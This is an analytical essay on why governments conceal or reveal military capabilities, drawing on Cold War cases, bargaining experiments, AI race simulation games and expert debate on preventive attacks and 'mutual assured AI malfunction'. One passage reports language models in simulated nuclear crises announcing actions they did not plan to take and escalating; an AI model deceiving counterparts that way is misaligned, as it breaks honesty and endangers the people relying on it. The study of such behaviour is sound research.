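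A government can also reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. James Holmes, a professor at the US Naval War College, suggests in a review of the theory (*Article Review 145*, 2020) that a navy could convince others that it can hit ships at a certain range while hiding the technical details of its missiles and sensors.

Holmes warns that crews who never practise with a secret weapon may use it badly. In the 1860s the French army developed the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, in such secrecy that it had little chance to learn how to use it, and the weapon made hardly any difference in the Franco-Prussian War. Modern planners have a similar problem. Green and Long report that participants in classified American war games may learn only that a secret capability exists and will work. One participant called such a capability "magic pixie dust".

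### Hunting Soviet submarines

Green and Long test their theory on American efforts to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s this tracking offered Washington warning of war that it could hardly get any other way. American officials also expected the Soviets to counter the tracking easily if they learned of it, so they guarded the secret closely.

John Walker and other spies in the US Navy revealed to Moscow that the United States could track Soviet submarines. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles, which allowed their submarines to stay close to home, where Soviet forces could protect them. The Americans needed years to recover part of their lost ability to track them.

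From about the 1980s, American admirals spoke much more openly about tracking submarines, including in testimony to Congress. The admirals had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines however much they learned. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show Moscow that the challenge was too great to overcome.

*Conceal or Reveal?* claims that the case confirms the theory, and both decisions fit it. But both come from one contest between the same two countries, and Long explains the change mostly by how hard it would be for the Soviets to respond. The case therefore provides less evidence about whether having substitutes matters.

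The theory also explains when governments reveal a capability, but not whether revealing it works. Long judges the later openness "fairly effective", but the evidence he describes mainly concerns American intentions. Soviet behaviour also had other causes. Holmes points out that better missiles let the Soviets keep their submarines near home, which suited their long-standing preference for defence.

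### When a rival can copy the capability

A rival may also respond by building the same thing. In *Correspondence* (2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog debate this risk of technological diffusion with Green and Long, whose work they criticize.

The risk is a serious problem for the theory because copying a weapon can take less time than repairing the weakness it exploits. Suppose a rival would need ten years to fix its air defences but only five to build the aircraft that defeats them. By Green and Long's test, the owner could safely reveal the aircraft if it had substitutes for it, but the rival might have the same aircraft five years later. Other countries might copy it too, including some that the owner did not intend to impress.

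How much this matters depends on how easily technology spreads. Researchers at CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, list four ways to acquire an invention: buying, begging, stealing and copying. None is sure to work, and a country that acquires an invention may still fail to build a better military with it. Secrecy gains little if the rival is about to make the same discovery. In the 1960s, for example, American officials expected Soviet submarine technology to follow close behind their own.

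### Bombers and a rigged missile test

Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington, is interested in disclosure that provokes a rival into wasting money. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, describes four American programmes that bear on this:

| Programme | What Washington showed, and when | Soviet behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| B-1, a bomber designed to fly under radar | Developed openly, cancelled in 1977, revived in 1981, in service from 1986 | Heavy spending on air defence, and a bomber that resembled the B-1 |
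| F-117, a small stealth aircraft | Existence of stealth announced in August 1980, aircraft unveiled in November 1988 | Air-defence budget rose 8% a year after the aircraft entered service in 1983 |
| B-2, a stealth bomber | Overall cost published in 1986, aircraft displayed in November 1988 | Attempts to buy its secrets from American engineers |
| Homing Overlay Experiment, a missile-defence test | Four tests in 1983 and 1984, the last reported as a success | Leaders took American missile defence seriously |

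The B-1 is the hardest of these to assess. American planners expected it to keep the Soviets spending on air defence, but the Soviets had spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons from 1945 to the early 1960s, well before the B-1 existed. Mahnken puts air defence at about 15% of the Soviet military budget even after the arrival of long-range missiles. The bomber didn't start this spending, but it may have steered it towards radars that could detect low-flying aircraft from above.

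The stealth aircraft were never completely secret. *Aviation Week* reported in June 1975 that the government was paying for research into an aircraft that radar couldn't detect. In August 1980, during the election campaign, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the technology existed. He did so partly to answer criticism of President Carter for cancelling the B-1 bomber, and partly because the budgets were about to become too large to hide. The Reagan administration then waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117.

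The United States kept the details of its stealth technology secret even after the technology's existence was known. Green and Long describe how French intelligence obtained a list of the Western technology that Soviet spies were seeking, and how the United States allegedly used the list to feed them false details about stealth. In 1988 the CIA reported that the Soviets knew a good deal about American stealth but found no evidence that they had a system to counter it. This fits Green and Long's idea that deception can protect a weapon after its existence is known. However, the Soviets might have failed to counter stealth even with accurate information, since the CIA had estimated in 1984 that they needed about ten years to develop a new system to do so.

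An air-defence budget growing by 8% a year would double in nine years, roughly what Mahnken's strategy would aim for. But the Soviets also faced new cruise missiles and the B-1 in those years. Their budget was already rising before Washington unveiled the F-117, so they were responding at least partly to leaks, spies and the announcement of 1980. The figure is consistent with a response to stealth, but we can't tell from it how much of the increase stealth caused.

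The missile-defence tests used an interceptor meant to hit an incoming warhead. The tests' directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that the Soviets would see a hit. In the first three tests, the interceptor missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth, the directors removed the explosives but made the target easier for the interceptor's sensors to find, and announced a success.

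Mahnken's evidence of the deception's effect comes from Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who recalled that his leaders "treated Reagan's statement as a real threat". But Dobrynin was describing their reaction to Reagan's announcement of a missile-defence programme, which doesn't show whether the tests fooled anyone. The Defense Department dropped the deception partly because exposure would have damaged the Soviet belief in American technical superiority. A government with a reputation for advanced technology therefore has more to lose if a bluff is exposed.

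A failed American project to build a high-flying bomber provides better evidence that a display can change what a rival builds. The Soviets developed the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile in response to fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which never entered service. The Americans switched to flying low, and both of these expensive systems were badly suited to stopping low-flying aircraft. The Americans had not planned this as a deception, since they had originally meant to build the bomber.

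Mahnken doubts that the United States could repeat such a strategy against China. The Soviet economy was much smaller than America's, so Washington could afford to spend more than it made Moscow spend. Against a richer rival, each display has to make the other side spend more than the owner does. China also discloses selectively, and revealed its DF-21D anti-ship missile in stages. Mahnken thinks this created doubt among its rivals without provoking a united response.

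### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

Mahnken shares Long's doubts about disclosure during a crisis. He thinks a new weapon is unlikely at that point to outweigh the political reasons for the conflict. Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) are more hopeful. Their model, in which an aggressor and a defender each see the other's gain as their own loss, supports the three uses of a display already mentioned: replacing military pressure, restraining a reckless rival and making up for failures on the battlefield.

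Jensen and colleagues imagine China surrounding Taiwan with ships and aircraft. If the United States was confident of its advantage, alone or with allies, it could reveal a new weapon instead of sending more forces. But they derive this option for a state challenging the status quo, and in their example the United States would be defending it.

Their argument about reckless rivals borrows from prospect theory, which holds that people gamble more to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A leader who feels that he is losing ground may take wild risks, and showing him a new weapon might make him judge the odds more soberly. But the same psychology could make the display backfire, because he may see the weapon as one more loss. The defender would need excellent intelligence about him to know which reaction to expect.

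New Russian displays would not be enough to confirm the prediction that Russia will reveal weapons to make up for its losses in Ukraine, because Russia was already revealing weapons before those losses. Mahnken notes that President Putin unveiled a set of new nuclear weapons in March 2018, four years before the full-scale invasion.

Jensen and colleagues describe their model in words rather than equations and illustrate it with imagined crises. They chose modelling partly because states hide or exaggerate their power, which makes the historical record uneven. That is a good reason to build a model, but a model can't show how often its conditions occur. Their claims are fairly modest. They mostly expect a display to gain time for negotiation, and Long accepts that gaining a couple of years may sometimes be worth losing a secret.

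### Missiles that didn't exist, and missiles nobody saw

The Soviet Union bluffed about its military strength for much of the 1950s. At a 1955 air show, it flew its few Bison bombers in a way that made the fleet look far larger. After the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Sputnik made the boast believable because its rocket could also carry a warhead to America. The launch proved that the Soviets could build such a missile but not how many they had, and some American forecasts expected hundreds within a few years.

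American satellite photographs of the Soviet Union, taken from August 1960, showed very few missiles. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told businessmen in Virginia that the United States could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in striking first. He said that Washington had no need to take Soviet boasts at face value, but he didn't mention the satellites. Mahnken treats the decision whether to reveal what one knows about a rival's weakness as parallel to the decision whether to reveal one's own weapons.

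After the speech, Khrushchev could no longer hide Soviet weakness by bluffing. Many historians think that weakness was one reason he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, along with his wish to protect the island from invasion.

In Cuba in 1962, Khrushchev hid weapons that he really had. Major John LaMonica's 2021 study for CSDS, a US Air Force centre for deterrence research, describes how close this came to disaster. On 19 October America's military chiefs recommended invading Cuba. By the next day eight Soviet missiles there were ready to launch, and the Americans didn't know that the missiles' nuclear warheads had arrived. A week later, American ships used practice depth charges and grenades to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to LaMonica, the captain meant to prepare the torpedo until a senior officer on board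 talked him out of it.

LaMonica rates several such cases by how secret the weapon was and how well it deterred. He rates Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons "very high" for secrecy and, because Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973, "none" for deterrence. The ratings are rough because he measures secrecy by what the owner tried to hide, not by what the attacker knew, and reports of an Israeli bomb had circulated for years before the attack. The Cuban cases are stronger evidence because the Americans did not know about the warheads or the torpedo.

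### Iraq and the difficulty of proving absence

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq destroyed much of its stock that summer without inspectors present and kept poor records of the destruction. Until 1995, it also denied having made biological weapons. When it later said it had nothing left, it could offer little proof, and its earlier lies gave others good reason to doubt it.

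Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, but they couldn't account for everything Iraq had once possessed. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and also found no stockpiles. It concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he had such weapons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi records, disputes that the ambiguity was mainly a deliberate bluff. In her account, the regime struggled both to decide how much of its past cheating to admit and to get its own officials to cooperate.

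Even an honest government would have had trouble proving that it had no hidden weapon. Suppose a suspicious state starts out 80% sure that a rival has one, and that each search has an even chance of finding it if it exists. One fruitless search lowers the suspicion to 67%, and four lower it to 20%. In the earlier example of preventive war, B attacked when its suspicion exceeded about 28%. With that threshold, the suspicious state would need four fruitless searches before it held back, or twenty-three if each search had only a one-in-ten chance of finding the weapon. These figures assume that each search is independent of the others, but inspectors will often miss a hiding place that an earlier team missed.

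Khrushchev's bluff collapsed when satellites could count missile sites. Iraq's bluff, if it was one, failed because no search could show that every hiding place was empty, so its denials did not convince.

### Threatening with a cyber weapon

A cyber weapon usually exploits a flaw in the target's software, so it is close to a pure case of Green and Long's problem. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017) that such weapons are better used than threatened. A vague threat is hard to believe, but a specific one helps the target find the flaw and repair it or reconfigure the system. A state can advertise its nuclear weapons, by contrast, without weakening them.

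Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about cyber operations against nuclear forces. If one state has secretly broken into the system its rival uses to launch nuclear missiles, it may press harder in a crisis because it thinks the missiles won't launch. The rival still believes they will, so it sees no reason to back down. Green and Long mention alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles this way. North Korea could largely defeat such efforts if it understood them.

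The difficulty varies with the target. A company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but an army may need years to replace faulty equipment in missiles or radar stations. An owner that knows of fifty flaws can also prove its skill by revealing one and keeping the others secret.

### The secrets missing from the record

Historians can study a concealed capability only after someone has exposed or declassified it. The United States flew a stealthy surveillance aircraft called TACIT BLUE 135 times between 1982 and 1985, but did not acknowledge its existence until 1996. Other capabilities from those years may still be secret.

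Studying only the secrets that were exposed can badly distort the lessons. Suppose governments hide 100 capabilities. Sixty stay hidden and achieve what their owners wanted, while spies or accidents expose the other 40. A historian who could study only those 40 would conclude that concealment always fails, although it succeeded in most cases. The prominence of Walker's spying in the submarine case may reflect this problem.

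The bias can also be in the other direction. Some programmes that are still secret were probably expensive failures, and Mahnken suspects that American military laboratories have a stockpile of cancelled projects. Successful bluffs are also missing from the record, because a rival that still believes a false claim doesn't record it as a bluff. The record therefore shows ways disclosure can succeed or fail, but not how often each happens. It is also largely American, and much of these studies' evidence on Soviet reactions comes from American intelligence estimates.

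### How an AI capability compares

| Case | Similarity to AI | Difference from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine tracking | The advantage may rest on a whole industry that a rival can't quickly match | Software can spread much faster than submarine technology |
| Stealth aircraft | The owner can show results while hiding the method | A stolen model could work at once, while a stolen drawing still needs a factory |
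| Rigged missile test | Outsiders can't easily tell a fair test from a staged one | A rival with similar models can check whether the result is plausible |
| Soviet missile bluff | One real success makes claims about much greater strength believable | No satellite can count what a model is able to do |
| Iraq | A government can hardly prove that it has no secret system | Training a leading model needs many chips, which inspectors could count |
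| Cyber weapon | A rival can repair a flaw once it has seen the attack | A model that finds new flaws remains useful after each repair |

AI models are easier to replace than most of these weapons. Companies finish new models every few months, so a government that shows what this year's model can do may lose little if it has next year's in reserve. Mahnken similarly advises disclosure for states that can quickly take the next step. Revealing a single breakthrough in method is riskier, because its owner may have nothing to replace it with.

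Whether a rival can counter an AI capability depends on how the capability is used. The rival can repair a particular flaw in its software, but it has no equivalent repair against an opponent that uses AI to plan better. When used for planning, a general-purpose model is more like the industrial "mountain" of the 1980s than like CANOPY WING. But if a government demonstrates that an AI can find software flaws, its rival may search all of its own systems, perhaps with its own AI, and fix flaws that the government could have exploited but never revealed.

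The older cases are least reassuring about copying. The United States kept its lead in stealth partly because the Soviets needed about a decade to develop a new system. A rival that already has chips and good researchers may need only to learn that an AI capability is possible, as other countries learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was, or to steal the model. Green and Long's two questions don't cover copying, so their theory would make disclosing an AI capability look safer than it is.

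Mahnken's strategy of provoking expensive responses also suits AI poorly. The Soviet Union gained little from interceptors built to stop bombers that never attacked. But a government that frightens its rival with an AI demonstration may prompt the rival to buy chips and build data centres, which it can use for almost anything, including overtaking the first government.

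## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

Researchers cannot rerun the London conference of 1945 without the atomic bomb, but in a laboratory they can run the same small dispute many times, change one condition and count how often the two sides fight. The players usually bargain over small sums, however, and no city is at stake. Simulation games give players roles closer to those of ministers and company heads, but researchers have much less control over the conditions.

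### Experiments on bargaining

In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), the political scientist Kai Quek tested Fearon's two main explanations of war, private information and the commitment problem, using bargaining experiments that separated the two. Conflict rose sharply when one player would later become stronger. In those cases, private information made no significant difference to how often players fought.

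If governments behave the same way, learning exactly how strong a rival is today will do little to reassure a state that expects that rival to pull ahead in AI. But an effect can be real even if the result isn't statistically significant. If private information raised the rate of conflict from 50% to 60%, a standard test comparing 100 pairs of players in each condition would detect the increase only about three times in ten. And if shifting power already makes most pairs fight, few peaceful pairs are left for private information to affect.

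In paid experiments on shifting power, Dustin Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) found that a higher chance of further rounds led to more wasteful outcomes, as its model predicted. People often cooperate better when they expect to meet again, but a longer future also makes a rival's coming strength more threatening. Likewise, in the earlier example of a growing AI capability, B attacks if it values next year's yield at 0.9 of this year's but accepts a deal if it values it at only 0.6.

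### Experiments on silence

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested unravelling in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their game, a sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or says nothing. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more when the guess is high.

If unravelling held, only a sender with a 1 would stay silent, and receivers would guess 1 after every silence. In the laboratory, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, but they withheld more than the theory predicts. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. Senders expected this, correctly on average, so withholding a low number was often sensible. The receivers' error was a problem mainly when they didn't get repeated feedback about the senders' actual numbers.

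Governments seldom get such feedback, because a rival's secret may stay hidden for decades. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that silence about AI would force weak states to reveal their weakness. It doesn't cover states that want to look weak, as China did before it entered the Korean War, because all the senders wanted high guesses. Their silence could only hide a low number, but a silent government may be hiding a system that would alarm its rivals.

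The sender also always knew its own number. An experiment on shared ignorance would have to hide a player's strength from that player too. An experimenter could write the player's strength on a card and show it to that player alone, to both players, or to neither. As in the earlier air-defence example, theory would predict fights only when that player alone has seen the card.

### Intelligence Rising

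*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. The games were played between September 2020 and July 2024 and took almost 200 hours in total.

The usual set-up has four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. A team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort without seeing the others' choices. It can keep its actions or its research secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

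The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, another roll determines whether the system is safe. The team therefore has to decide without knowing whether its system is safe, and its rivals don't know either. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team a chance to delay. Immediate safety concerns never led a team to delay, even though many players knew about the risks.

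Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38. Of these, 22 were for university or other training courses, student groups or academic groups; seven for think tanks or other non-governmental organisations; four for AI companies; two for insurers; and three for other groups. In at least ten games, most players already worked in AI development or governance. Players were mostly young, educated and from Europe or North America.

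The conclusions come from three facilitators, who also helped to design the game and write the study. They completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. For the study, each one separately listed what he had learned, and the three then sorted their answers into themes in a session led by a fourth co-author. They had also exchanged lessons for years, so their recollections are not independent. For most patterns they give a rough frequency instead of a count:

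| What players did | How often | What in the game may encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Acted in secret against their public statements | In most games | Teams can keep actions secret |
| Broke an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly | Usually at least one party, in the few games with such an agreement | The facilitator asks each party privately whether it will cheat |
| Attacked the leader to stop it finishing first | In "quite a few" games | The session is about to end, and only some teams can win |

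A company can deceive others by signing a treaty against advancing AI until safety research is complete, then continuing the work in secret. In the simulation games, American companies hid their actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies did, so an American negotiator might unknowingly tell China something false.

The finding about broken agreements doesn't show that most players are untrustworthy. If four parties sign a treaty and each independently has a 30% chance of cheating, at least one will cheat in 76% of games. The finding still matters, because one cheat may be enough to wreck an agreement on AI. The small number of agreements also makes the true rate of breakdown uncertain. If there had been five agreements and four had broken down, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from 28% to over 99%.

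The more effort players had put into verification, the harder the facilitators made it to cheat. Players had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on rigorous checks. Hurried negotiations near the end usually failed. Players rarely prioritised auditing the companies' laboratories, which could have exposed secret work.

### Why players attacked the leader

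The study's 2024 preprint, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, states in its summary that races often split the teams into national blocs and that the "loser" uses military action to stop the "winner" from deploying its AI. The journal version is more cautious about how often this happens, and its main example is a cyber operation in which China and Tencent try to halt Alphabet's research or steal the result. Some games involved armed conflict, and players used nuclear weapons in a few.

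In that example, China and Tencent learn of Alphabet's progress from published research or by spying, so an attack on the leader can follow from either deliberate openness or failed secrecy. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games, and it often surprised the victims near the end of a game. A government that relies on concealment may therefore give its rival both knowledge of its progress and the technology itself, without getting anything in return.

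Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that building up military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. Teams inevitably built up their armed forces in public, while they could often develop cyber weapons in secret. This is some of the most direct evidence from the games in favour of disclosure. But players also seemed to feel that a cyberattack broke fewer norms than a military one, so they may simply have been readier to use cyber weapons.

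Openness also had a drawback, since a race almost always developed between the companies when all research was public. But if teams kept their safety research private, some finished the game with much less of it than others. A team might withhold its safety research for fear of giving away clues about its capabilities.

The losing side often feared what the winner would do afterwards. Without an earlier agreement to protect other states' independence, players could see a rival's deployment as a threat to their country's existence. The facilitators came to see such an agreement as critical, but they couldn't say what would stop the winner from breaking it. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and it arose even though players were free to invent almost any solution.

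The designers deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected, partly to persuade players that progress might be quick. They later found this pace surprisingly accurate. Even so, it gives players less time to negotiate, and they have none once the session ends. A player who attacks on the last turn doesn't face the consequences of the war that follows. Real governments would, which may make them more cautious, although a government that expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might also feel it had reached the last turn.

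Players also had to imagine how a foreign government thinks. They were mostly Europeans and Americans, and many were less comfortable playing China than playing a Western country. They tended to portray the Chinese government as careful about AI safety. This portrayal reflects the players' own beliefs about China, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond to an American disclosure.

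The simulation games are better at finding possible chains of events than at estimating how likely they are. A defence ministry could learn from them that publishing a result might prompt a cyberattack, and plan for it, but it couldn't calculate the risk from a phrase like "quite a few".

### RAND's games

Breakwater deals more directly with attacks on a rival's AI programme. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes it as a game about when the United States or China might use cyberattacks, military force or other means to slow the other's progress. The attacker might want to secure its own lead or keep the other country from building AGI first.

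The game is also meant to show how beliefs about the path and timing of AI development affect strategy and willingness to take risks. A disclosure can change these beliefs, or only beliefs about what current models can do. Suppose both governments know exactly what today's best model can do, but one expects AGI in two years and the other in ten. The first has much more reason to attack soon. Showing it another test result might not weaken that reason unless the result also changed its forecast.

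RAND presents what it has learned from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, which is appropriate for a new game. To test whether beliefs about timing cause attacks, researchers would need to run the same scenario with many groups, varying only whether the forecast is short or long.

Two other RAND exercises cover different parts of the problem. Tsunami, described in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), is a game about national leaders bringing AGI into their societies under economic, military and cultural pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which players face a sudden crisis for American security, and one player, as National Security Advisor, leads the discussion of what the crisis means. This format is well suited to studying how officials interpret alarming news about AI, which the bargaining models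 leave out because they treat each government as a single decision-maker.

### Language models as players

Researchers can run crisis games cheaply by having language models play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. He compared what the models signalled with what they did, so his results bear on whether a rival can trust a signal.

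The models sometimes announced actions they didn't plan to take. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides found each other's threats credible. The models never gave way or withdrew, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. If human leaders behaved like this, making a threat more credible would be dangerous. But the signals were mostly about a leader's intentions, whereas demonstrating an AI system shows a government's capabilities.

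It is also unclear why models escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), subtitled "We Don't Know," describes a simulation in which AI players acted for two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. Models have learned from huge amounts of human writing, including histories and thrillers, and small changes to their instructions can alter their choices. Unlike leaders, they don't fear death or losing office. Researchers could therefore measure one model's habits very precisely over a thousand runs and still learn little about a president's. Those habits would matter more directly if a president were taking advice from the same model.

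## Expert assessments: how a rival might respond to advanced AI

No government has yet had to respond to a rival with far more advanced AI. Specialists in war and technology have tried to reason out how a government would, and their structured arguments are a form of evidence. When they set out their assumptions and reasoning step by step, readers can find the exact point of disagreement. But argument can't establish how often a response would occur. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the experts work together, as several RAND researchers in this debate do. Most of the authors are American or European, so their claims about Beijing are outsiders' judgements.

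### What a rival could do

A government that learns of a rival's major AI capability, or suspects one, has roughly six responses:

| Response | Belief that makes it attractive | What may hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack openly | The rival will soon be unbeatable | Retaliation, perhaps nuclear |
| Sabotage covertly | A small blow can cause a long delay | Discovery, or too little effect |
| Race | The gap is small enough to close | Expense and the risk of accidents |
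| Steal | The rival's secrets are within reach | Good security, or too few chips to run a stolen model |
| Seek terms | The rival would keep a bargain | Fear of later betrayal |
| Disbelieve | The claim is hype or a bluff | Evidence the government can check for itself |

A rival could combine several of these responses, for instance by negotiating while its spies copy the model. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes the wide range of actions that the first two rows cover. An attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves, or the people who build and finance them. It could use missiles, hacking, sabotage, assassination, threats or propaganda. States have used or considered nearly all of these methods against rivals developing nuclear weapons.

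Mueller warns that China's leaders may have no interest in attacking American AI. They could let the Americans reach AGI first, learn from them through espionage, and expect to make better use of the technology. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. If so, an American demonstration of AI capabilities would prompt espionage rather than an attack.

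*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, expects China to follow American AI progress closely and judges that American security probably couldn't prevent this. It adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will ever lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. Beijing could therefore have accurate information about an American breakthrough and still dismiss it.

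### How likely is a preventive attack?

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They assumed rapid progress towards AGI and examined its political effects. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and found a state more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which include strikes short of war.

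"Low" here is a judgement based on scenarios, not a frequency. Even a 1% annual risk would add up to almost 10% over a decade.

A simple calculation shows which beliefs matter. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive strategic advantage, and 200 in a nuclear war. It asks how likely the rival is to gain that advantage if left alone, and how likely an attack is to prevent it. Multiplying the two chances by 100 gives the benefit of attacking, which the government compares with the danger of nuclear war:

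| Chance the rival would gain the advantage | Chance an attack would stop it | Highest risk of nuclear war worth running |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 90% | 22.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

Uncertainty can therefore make a government more or less likely to attack. A new doubt gives it a reason to attack if it had thought its rival harmless, but holds it back if it had been sure of both the danger and its own success. The abstract of another RAND paper, which an Argentine defence university reposted under the title *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, makes the same general point about preventive action.

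The effect of disclosure also depends on which facts a government discloses. Suppose it proves that its AI is powerful and also shows that the programme is spread over hundreds of sites. The rival's first estimate might rise from 50% to 90% while its second falls from 50% to 10%. The highest risk worth running would then drop from 12.5% to 4.5%, even though the rival takes the capability much more seriously.

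The finding about monopolies implies that a state that is behind could provoke the leader into striking by revealing that it has almost caught up. A leader that already has AGI knows that the technology works, and may have new weapons that make an attack look easier.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some experts think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and disable the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. Every state would expect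 such a bid to "invite a debilitating response", so none would make one.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also feared an unrestrained race because officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI rather than fall behind (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Under MAIM, rivals who feared a loss of control would intervene before officials took that risk.

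MAIM works only if each state can see what the others are building. A state that hid its progress until the end would give its rivals no chance to interfere. Facilities also have to stay vulnerable, so Mueller lists deliberately exposing infrastructure as one possible way to reassure a rival. He notes that the American AI industry is so large, and has so much spare capacity, that making it vulnerable enough would be difficult. Its private owners might also object.

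Mueller and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr criticised the proposal in a March 2025 commentary. One of the three restates the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, so the threat isn't credible. The paper also argues that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. It adds that the threat probably wouldn't stop progress either, since a state might hope to reach superintelligence before anyone struck.

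The objection about targets is strongest against bombing. Saboteurs wouldn't need to destroy every data centre if they could corrupt the model or take away the few people who understood it. But Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and Mueller notes that attacks small enough for the attacker to deny may do less damage.

The objection about thresholds is harder to answer. Even METR and Anthropic couldn't agree on whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. MAIM's defenders could reply that a vague threshold can still deter. Mueller himself observes that a precise red line lets an opponent safely come right up to it, while a vaguer threat might keep the opponent further away. But vagueness also makes a frightened government more likely to attack a programme that posed no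 danger.

Threatening to retaliate in kind would also do little to deter a state that is losing. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who gladly trades a rook for the opponent's queen. If the leader's AI programme is worth 100 and the laggard's 40, destroying both closes a gap of 60.

Hendrycks defended deterrence in another 2025 article, written with Khoja. They claimed that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". This is a reason to want something stronger than promises, but it doesn't make a threat of sabotage more credible.

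### Would speed and openness calm a rival?

Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the long approach to AGI, when nobody can tell how far anyone else has got. She starts from the security dilemma, described by the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Rivals who can't tell a defensive system from an offensive one assume the worst and build more weapons. In time, they may come to think waiting is more dangerous than striking. She sees this pattern in the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

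Fast and visible progress would shorten the dangerous period. Kreps also expects AGI to help once it arrives, by forecasting how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. Each country could keep its own system if all of them tested theirs in similar ways and reported the results in a common format. Opposing leaders might then begin a crisis with similar expectations.

Kreps's case assumes "a moderate level of transparency", in which important governments and leading companies can see benchmark results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, but not the training data or the full design. Yet she admits that the openness meant to make racing safe also creates a prisoner's dilemma, which gives racing states a reason to withhold information. A state that opens up when its rival doesn't may find itself at a disadvantage, and China might calculate that secrecy would help it in a crisis.

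Kreps suggests building transparency in small steps that others can check, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring data centres' energy use. Since these methods measure only inputs, a government might know that a race was under way but not who was winning, which is close to the ambiguity she wants to end. Benchmarks could reduce this uncertainty, but not by much if they are as hard to interpret as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

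Rapid progress also makes information go out of date sooner. If a capability doubles every four months, a six-month-old figure understates it by a factor of nearly three. Evidence from the early Cold War is also mixed. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that American overconfidence about Soviet progress may have helped prevent an attack in the 1940s. The Cuban Missile Crisis began when the United States discovered the missiles.

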